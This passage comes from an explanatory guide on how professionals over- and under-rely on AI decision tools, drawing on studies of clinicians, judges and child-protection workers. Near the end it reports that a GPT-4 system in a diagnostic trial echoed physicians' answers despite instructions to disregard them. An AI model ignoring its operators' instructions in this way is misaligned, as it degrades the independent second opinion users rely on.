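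The objection matters little to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, because a wrong recommendation harms patients whether or not a colleague's mistake would have been equally persuasive. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because if doctors are bad at spotting plausible errors from any source, warning them about AI will do less good than giving them an easy way to check the claim.

### Ignoring good advice

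*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear recent example of under-reliance. Five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without help from AI. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases may need a new valve. Half of the patients had severe stenosis, and the AI correctly flagged all 100.

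The cardiologists detected 79.4% of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They still missed about 16 in every 100 severe cases with the AI, even though the right answer was available every time. Most errors involved low-gradient stenosis, in which the valve is badly narrowed but the pressure difference across it looks modest. None of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's advice. They read the scans faster with it, in about four and a half minutes instead of six.

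Some rejections were reasonable, since the AI also flagged 18 patients whose stenosis was only moderate. About 85% of its flags were correct in this sample, and the share would be lower in a clinic where severe disease is rarer. Five readers from one hospital are too few to generalise from. Playford and colleagues report a significant improvement in accuracy when they leave out the one cardiologist who got worse, but they chose that analysis after seeing the results. They developed the AI, and one of them works for the company Echo IQ.

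*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a larger experiment that isolates the effect of the information's source. In it, 372 Danish primary care physicians assessed invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, a paper strip that changes colour in urine, and for others it came from a hypothetical AI tool. Both had the same stated accuracy, catching 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one.

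The right response follows from Bayes' rule and is the same whatever the test is called. Out of 100 patients with a 50% chance of infection before the test, 50 have an infection, and 40 of those test positive. Of the 50 without an infection, 20 also test positive. A positive result should therefore raise the estimate to 40 out of 60, or 67%, and a negative result should lower it to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

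Yet physicians moved their estimates by about 18 percentage points after a dipstick result and 11 after an AI result, or 41% less. About a third of those with the AI barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The rest used the AI result, but not always well. As the example shows, a negative result should move the estimate further than a positive one. Physicians allowed for this with the dipstick but gave too little weight to a negative AI result, and prescribed more antibiotics as a consequence.

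These results look like the opposite of automation bias, though familiarity could explain much of the gap. Doctors have used the dipstick for years, whereas the AI tool was new to them. Huang and colleagues also planted no errors, so their experiment shows that physicians discount AI advice on average, but not how they would treat a plainly wrong recommendation.

Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar (2023) tested 227 radiologists on 324 chest X-ray cases, varying who saw an AI prediction and who saw the patient's history. The history improved diagnosis, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray they had just looked at. Huang and colleagues found the same double counting in physicians, who reacted to a dipstick result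 even after learning that the AI had already taken it into account. A person can therefore under-rely on a tool and still become too confident when it agrees with her.

Ignoring alerts is the most common form of under-reliance, though not every ignored alert is an example. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2018 study of alerts for hospital inpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that staff overrode 73% of those about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged 60% of overrides appropriate. If that share holds for these three types of alert, staff rightly dismissed about 44 of every 100 and wrongly dismissed about 29.

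Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as the number of alerts grows. In a 2017 study, Ancker and colleagues measured it among 112 primary care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit, and fell further when more of them were repeats. So adding a useful alert may also make staff less likely to respond to existing ones.

### Do a person and a tool do better together?

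*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pooled 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is the largest test of the idea that a person and an AI will correct each other's mistakes, which is often used to justify keeping a person in charge.

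Results varied around this average, depending on the type of task and whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combining people with AI reduced performance in decision tasks, where people choose among set options. It seemed to improve performance in creation tasks such as writing, although only about a tenth of the results concerned creation and the gain could be due to chance. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person worsened the results by 0.54. A plausible reason is that someone who knows the task well can also tell when the advice is wrong.

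Rosbach and colleagues report that, in a 2012 meta-analysis by Goddard and colleagues, wrong advice from decision-support tools raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. If doctors got 20 of 100 cases wrong unaided, they would get about 25 wrong with such advice.

The outcome varies a lot from task to task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone give the examples of spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores, although the model alone did far better. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to classify deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports.

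| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Open-ended diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Artery reports, junior radiologists | 62% | 87% | 88% |
| Artery reports, senior radiologists | 77% | 87% | 92% |

Senior radiologists using the model did better than either the seniors or the model alone, which is encouraging. Junior radiologists improved more but ended up level with the model, which suggests that they mostly adopted its answers. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested the model on 866 arteries and the radiologists on 400 of them. They also scored answers against what experts derived from the report, which may differ from what was in the artery.

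Large screening trials also show benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists with AI support did better than the AI would have done by itself.

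The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more workplaces may now resemble the experiments in which adding a person lowered accuracy. Employers therefore can't assume that a reviewer improves accuracy. This doesn't justify removing the person from decisions about benefits or surgery, where accuracy on a test set is only one of the things that matter.

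### Signs in daily work

Asking people how much they trust a tool reveals little about how they use it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither general attitudes to AI nor ratings of the system's reliability predicted how participants treated the patients. People are also poor judges of how a tool has affected them. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) could not tell when the AI's influence had helped them and when it had done harm.

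What people do is more informative, although each sign in this table also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker's written reasons repeat the tool's and mention nothing else in the file | Over-reliance | The tool picked out the facts that matter |
| A doctor changes her diagnosis after seeing the output but can't name a fact that changed her mind | Over-reliance | She recognised a pattern she finds hard to put into words |
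| A loan officer spends the same few seconds on simple and complicated applications | Over-reliance | He studied the files before opening the score |
| Staff go on agreeing as often as before after an update that made the tool worse | Over-reliance | The fault affects cases this team rarely sees |
| Missed problems cluster in cases without an alert | Errors of omission | Staff looked, but these problems are hard to find |
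| Nurses close one type of alert within a second, nearly every time | Under-reliance | That alert is nearly always false |
| A recruiter's ratings never move after she sees the score | Under-reliance | She had already considered the same facts |
| One doctor overrides far more often than colleagues with similar patients | Under-reliance | She knows something about the tool that they don't |

Users are best placed to notice the second sign, because only they know what they thought before they saw the output. Noticing most of the other signs requires records from many cases, which managers have and individual users usually lack. The explanations in the last column are why a manager should look at some of the actual cases before speaking to anyone. If nurses always close an alert, for example, fixing it may help more than reminding them.

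Complaints can be few because staff accept every output, or because they gave up on the tool months ago and no longer bother to report problems, so a low number is not in itself a good sign.

### Experience, time pressure and the effort of checking

Experience protects against over-reliance but seems to increase the risk of under-reliance. The pathologists with more years in the job and more confidence in their unaided estimates gave the AI's prediction less weight. In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than the beginners, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning fluently. Those with more clinical training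 were much less influenced by its wrong answers, though still influenced to some degree.

The same resistance is harmful when the tool is right. Less experienced cardiologists in the aortic stenosis study appeared more willing to accept the AI's help, although the difference was not significant. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support, though the results were inconsistent. Telling everyone in a department to be more sceptical could therefore help trainees but make consultants' decisions worse.

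Confidence is a less dependable guide than experience. The pathologists felt more confident with the AI's help, and the more confident they felt when they had it, the more weight they gave its prediction. A user who feels sure after reading the output should therefore consider whether she was already sure before reading it.

Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half the images and estimated how much each expert's final answer depended on her own earlier estimate and on the AI's prediction. Under the countdown, the weight on her own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts made errors by following the AI equally often in both conditions, but these errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. Each average is based on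 only 19 errors. A countdown also doesn't fully reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases, and other experiments have found that people rely on automation less when rushed.

Time pressure can make people rely less on a tool as well as more. Busy clinicians dismiss more alerts, while rushed pathologists accept more of the AI's estimate. Both responses probably save time, since accepting an estimate provides a finished answer and dismissing an alert avoids extra work.

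The effort of checking has a similar effect. In a randomised experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The stakes were low, but the same obstacle exists in offices. A caseworker who can settle a doubtful address with one phone call will probably catch more errors than a colleague who must request a file from another agency and wait a week, even if they have the same tool and training.

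## Weighing an output and deciding whether to follow it

An output is one piece of evidence about a case, and the user usually has others. A doctor who gets an alert about a patient may have examined him that morning and spoken to his daughter. She often can't find out whether the alert is right before she has to act. But she can work out how far it should change her own estimate of the risk, and then whether the new estimate justifies doing anything. That takes five steps:

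1. Check that the tool suits this kind of case and that its inputs are right. A score developed on adults is little use for a 14-year-old, and a pulse that someone typed as 180 instead of 80 can trigger an alert by itself.
2. Make your own estimate, as a number if possible, and preferably before reading the output.
3. Update that estimate according to how reliable the tool is.
4. Look for relevant facts that the tool did not have, leaving out any that you have already counted.
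5. Accept the output, edit it or override it, and be able to name the reason.

The first step is easier if the provider has disclosed the intended patients and the inputs, as the FDA recommends. Some professionals already do a quick version of this step. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges thought aloud while using a pretrial risk tool. They scanned the risk factors for anything unusual or inconsistent with the rest of the file, and otherwise went straight to the recommendation. A scan like this will catch an absurd entry but not a missing conviction, because the omission looks the same as a clean record.

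### What an alert is worth

Suppose a hospital's software warns doctors about patients who may deteriorate in the next day. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate. The software flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Will stay stable | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

So 80 of the 170 alerts are right, or 47%. That figure fits a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else. To combine the alert with what she does know, she needs its likelihood ratio: how often the alert appears for patients who will deteriorate, divided by how often it appears for those who won't. Here that is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. She converts her own estimate into odds, multiplies, and converts the result back:

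odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

If she had put the risk at 40%, the odds were 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 5.33, which is a risk of 84% (5.33 divided by 6.33). When no alert appears, the same steps apply with a ratio of 0.22 (20% divided by 90%).

| Her own estimate | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
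| 40% | 84% | 13% |

The patient at 2% will probably be fine despite the alert, which may have gone off because the nurse took his pulse just after he had climbed the stairs. The patient at 40% is probably in trouble if he triggers an alert. Without one, his risk is still 13%, above the ward's average of 10%, so a worried doctor shouldn't treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear.

Whether 14% is enough to act on depends on the action. Repeating the readings takes a few minutes and may well be justified, but moving the patient to intensive care would not be. A recommendation combines an estimate of risk with somebody's view of what to do at that level of risk, and only the estimate is evidence about the case. Users do not always distinguish the two. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding recommendations to a risk tool changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed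 the same.

People also tend to change their estimates by the wrong amounts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to advice when they don't know how reliable its source is. In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and estimated again. They changed their estimates most when they had been almost certain and the AI contradicted them, and less when they had been unsure. A fixed likelihood ratio implies the opposite. In the ward example, the alert adds 12 percentage points to an estimate of 2% and 44 points to an estimate of 40%. Participants who had details of the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern.

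Someone who is nearly certain can be right to change her estimate a lot when an output contradicts it, because she may realise that she misread the evidence. But a doctor with a good reason for an estimate of 2% should recheck that reason before she raises the estimate to 50% in response to an alert.

### When the user and the tool read the same record

Multiplying the odds by 8 is correct only if the alert is independent of the doctor's evidence, both among patients who will deteriorate and among those who will stay stable. Within each group, the software must be as likely to flag patients who already look ill to her as those who don't.

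The user's estimate and the tool's output are often not independent, because both draw on the same record. Suppose a doctor starts from the ward's average risk of 10% and raises her estimate to 40% because the patient has a fast pulse and low blood pressure. If the software calculates its alert from those two readings alone, the alert adds no new information, and the right estimate is still 40%. Raising it to 84% because of the alert would count the readings twice. But if she had reached 40% because the patient's skin was grey and his daughter found him confused, and the software had neither fact, 84% would be about right. In most cases the doctor's evidence and the software's partly overlap, so the right estimate is somewhere between 40% and 84%.

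*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this double counting mathematically. When the AI's information overlaps with the user's, the AI adds less than it seems to, and the user counts the shared part twice. Neither problem occurs without overlap.

The radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) conclude that unless radiologists can correct their errors in weighing AI predictions, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Most individual users can't choose that arrangement, but they can find out which inputs the tool uses. When the tool agrees with them, they can then check whether any of their own reasons rely on information it didn't use. If none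 do, the agreement should add little to their confidence.

### Weight on advice

Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with a simple ratio. Their usual set-up has a person make an estimate, receive advice and give a final estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it the judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone who makes the final decision. The ratio is:

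weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a loan officer estimates a 10% chance of default, the software estimates 30% and she settles on 15%, she has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points between the two estimates, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. An officer who starts at 29%, sees 30% and ends at 31% has a weight of 2, although she moved only 2 percentage points.

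The right weight depends on how precise each source is. Under the formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), someone who considers the tool *r* times as precise as her own first estimate should give it a weight of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). That is 0.5 if the two are equally precise and 0.75 if the tool is three times as precise. By giving the software a weight of 0.25, the loan officer is acting as if it were a third as precise as she is. If it has a better record than hers on such loans, she should give it more weight.

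This formula takes a weighted average, which is reasonable when user and tool are both estimating the same quantity, such as the value of a house, and each may be off. It works poorly for an alarm such as the ward alert, because two independent warnings justify more concern than either does alone, and an average can never exceed the higher of the two. If the doctor treats 47% as the tool's advice, going from 40% to 84% gives a weight of about 6, yet that move is correct when her evidence is independent.

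An average weight also can't show appropriate reliance, because it mixes cases where the tool was right with cases where it was wrong.

### When a language model gives the advice

A likelihood ratio requires known rates of hits and false alarms. Nobody has these rates for whatever question a doctor types into a chatbot, and a percentage in the reply doesn't supply them, so she has to check the content of the answer instead.

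In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest symptoms, answered four questions, and could revise each answer after consulting GPT-4. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. At first, only 12% of the physicians correctly chose to send the patient to the emergency department. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so part of the gain could come from having a second attempt.

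GPT-4 could not read the heart trace in the study, so the researchers gave it a written summary that mentioned an abnormality some physicians may have missed. The model's advice therefore depended on someone else's reading of the trace, and a doctor in that position should look at the trace herself. The model's recommendations were consistent during the study, but when the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, a later version sometimes suggested a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

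Checking every sentence of a long answer would take longer than doing the work unaided, so it is more efficient to test the step that would change the decision if it were wrong. In this case, the risk questions depended on the patient's HEART score, a points system for chest pain. The abnormality on the trace was worth one point, and the patient was at moderate risk with or without it. A doctor unsure about the trace could recalculate the score, see that the category stays the same, and move on. If that point had moved him from low to moderate risk, she would need to examine the trace.

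When the deciding step depends on a source, she should open it and confirm that it exists, covers patients like hers, and supports the claim. When the step depends on a fact about the case, such as a date or a dose, she should check it against the original record. Peh and colleagues observe that knowing models invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

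Asking the model to confirm a belief is a weak check. Some of the physicians typed in what they believed about a drug and asked whether it was correct, which makes the model more likely to agree. An open question, such as "Which drugs should this patient avoid, and why?", gives less of a hint about the expected answer. Asking the same question twice can show that an answer is unstable, but two matching answers from one model are not independent evidence.

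### Do overrides improve decisions?

Professionals who override a tool believe that they have a better answer. The most detailed test of this belief, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, they could consider only whether the defendant was likely to miss court or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

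Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate it because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everybody below a given score, and the outcomes of those releases indicate how everyone below that score would behave. The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved. A judge who trusts the tool's ranking but prefers to release more people does exactly as well as the tool in this comparison, so any difference in performance comes from disagreement about who is risky.

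About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the tool, but individual results were too imprecise to identify them, so the court couldn't have given discretion only to the best judges.

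In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random subset, the judge saw a tool's recommendations for or against cash bail. Seeing them raised the judge's agreement with the tool from about 70% to 76% but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the tool in every case would probably have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, largely because the tool chose cash bail more often than the judge did for people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

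The findings may differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which tests how well the tool ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, including its threshold for bail. A tool can rank people well but set too strict a threshold, in which case a judge who overrides it to be more lenient will often be right.

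A hiring study had a result closer to the bail study's. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who more often overrode a hiring tool ended up with worse employees.

### Child-protection workers and wrong scores

Overrides look better in child protection. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. A technical fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into the calculation, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and examined the screeners' decisions between August 2016 and December 2017.

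Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high misled the screeners more, except at the top of the scale. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate a family in the highest-risk category, but they still investigated only 66% of these families, and 57% of those placed there by mistake.

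The screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They could still open the original records, which contained the correct history, and they had learned to do the job before the tool arrived. Someone trained only with the score might do worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because they analysed an accident rather than an experiment.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,681 children and about 170 workers, whereas the Dane County trial evaluated a single judge. Teams deciding which families to investigate could see a risk score for a random selection of reports. Children in those reports had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other reports. When teams could see the scores, they chose differently among families with similar scores, but they investigated no more families overall and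 no more of those with high scores.

Deciding not to investigate a child with the maximum score of 20 goes against the tool, so these cases are especially informative. When teams could not see the score, such children later suffered much more harm than average, by about 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see it. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. So the teams were better at judging which high-risk children could safely go without a visit when they could see the score. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided. The teams with the tool appeared to do better, but the difference could be due to chance.

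Following a score more closely can also help. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

Fairness, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to override an output. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the Allegheny tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did. This finding is about how investigations were distributed across racial groups, so it doesn't show that each override was correct.

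### Private information and noise

Angelova and colleagues call facts that the user has and the tool lacks private information. This information is the best justification for an override, but how people use it also explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides. The more accurate judges differed from the less accurate ones in how they used everything in the file other than the score. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, for similar defendants, and used the information in the score in much the same way.

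The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from court staff about, for example, a threat to a victim. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, they placed more importance on characteristics such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, drug use and money. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

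Noise is variation in decisions that has nothing to do with the outcome. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes evidence of it from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges. A plausible reason is that the model learned what the judges generally did but not how they varied from day to day. Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with models of their own decisions. The more accurate judges beat their models, but the less accurate ones did worse than theirs, so whatever these judges added to the recorded facts was making their decisions worse.

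This may help explain why the child-protection teams did well. Their tool used only past records, and its designers deliberately left out the new allegation. The teams therefore had important information that the score lacked, and they knew what it was. When they could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases.

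### Accept, edit or override

Before overriding an output, a user can ask whether the tool already had the fact she is relying on and whether that fact bears on the outcome. The table applies these two questions to a doctor who wants to dismiss the ward alert.

| Her reason | Did the software have it? | Does it bear on the risk? | How good a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse took his pulse after he had climbed the stairs | No | Yes, it explains the reading | Strong |
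| His blood pressure is normal | Yes | Yes | Weak, as the alert already reflects it |
| The last three alerts were false | No | Hardly | Weak: with 53% of alerts false, three in a row turn out false about one time in seven |
| He resembles a patient who did well | No | Probably not | Weak |

Editing suits an output that is partly right. A doctor may agree that a patient needs an antibiotic but lower the suggested dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, or a caseworker may keep a drafted letter and correct the income figure. Correcting a detail can feel like reviewing the whole output, so before changing the dose, the doctor should ask whether she would have prescribed the drug at all.

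Accepting an output should also have a reason, even if it is only that the case is within the tool's scope, the inputs are right and nothing in the file contradicts the output. If she feels uneasy but can't name a fact that explains why, the feeling may come from experience or from the last bad case she saw, and she can't easily tell which. Taking the readings again or phoning the family may give her a fact she can weigh.

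## Choosing when advice appears and how it is explained

A doctor can make her own estimate before reading a tool's recommendation only if the software doesn't show it as soon as she opens the record. The people who design and configure the tool choose whether advice appears first, after she gives her own answer, on request, or only when it conflicts with what she has done. They also choose whether to include a confidence figure or reasons.

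A screen can reduce over-reliance, the usual reason designers give for these choices, simply by making people reject more advice of every kind. Suppose a tool is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a new screen makes users 10 percentage points less likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. They avoid 2.5 errors but lose 7.5 correct answers. To keep accuracy the same, the screen would have to lower acceptance of wrong advice three times as much as it lowers acceptance of right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of displaying advice from a tool with this accuracy. The displays changed how often people agreed with the AI but didn't make them better at telling its good advice from its bad.

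### Making users answer first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes users think for themselves, such as committing to a judgement before they see the advice. A user who has already made a judgement can compare it with the advice, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look at the case again.

The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI chose the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions. In some versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, while in others participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

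| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it erred | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI erred | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step. Rejecting some good advice therefore offset most of the gain from following less bad advice. Even with a forcing step, participants did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another.

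Participants found the forcing versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a design based on which one users prefer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) supports this. In that study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before the AI carried it out. A step that made them examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no mental load, but they rated a step built around "what if" questions as more helpful.

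### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In a harder test of cognitive forcing, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined whether doctors would notice that an AI tool was breaking down (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students; the rest were doctors in training and experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in validation.

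Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first and gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The AI's real accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

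As the AI became less accurate, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing its advice. The judge-first group's unaided answers did not get significantly less accurate over the session. Participants could hear the difference about as well at the end as at the beginning, but the AI's advice led them to give more wrong answers.

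Answering first did not help. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, every mistake matched the AI's answer, so the judge-first group agreed with it in nearly half the cases. The gap between the groups is uncertain, since the published averages and spreads give a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment is better evidence that making people judge first failed to protect them than that it harmed them.

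Only six participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers dropped before trust in the AI did, although those answers were just as good as before. The stated 96% may have encouraged this. They call the explanation tentative and list several limits. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the AI's performance declined faster and more completely than it would with most real faults. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the AI's total failure in the last block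 from that of the mismatched pictures.

### Advice before or after the diagnosis

Whether physicians saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answers made little difference in a trial with a more capable tool and a richer task. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. The other wrote their answers using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise them. In both groups, the system could also list where physician and AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

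Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%. Those who first answered on their own scored 75%, then 82% after using the AI. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

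These scores are weak evidence of how well physicians were protected from bad advice. The AI averaged 87% on its own, and its answers contained no planted errors, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would have tended to raise their scores. Some of the second group's improvement may also have come from attempting the case a second time. In 8% of that group's cases, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell after the physician consulted the AI.

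The trial also found that the AI sometimes followed the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. Like a colleague who has read the first opinion, a model that has seen the user's answer gives a less useful second opinion. Software that asks for the user's judgement first should withhold it from the model until the model has answered.

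Some products show their advice while the doctor is still talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 75% of the time with the tool and 62% without it, and consultations took about 11% longer with it. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56% of cases where the doctor could see the advice and 39% where the doctor couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, and doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, as they did in the 39%. One author is affiliated with the tool's maker.

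### What could reconcile the results

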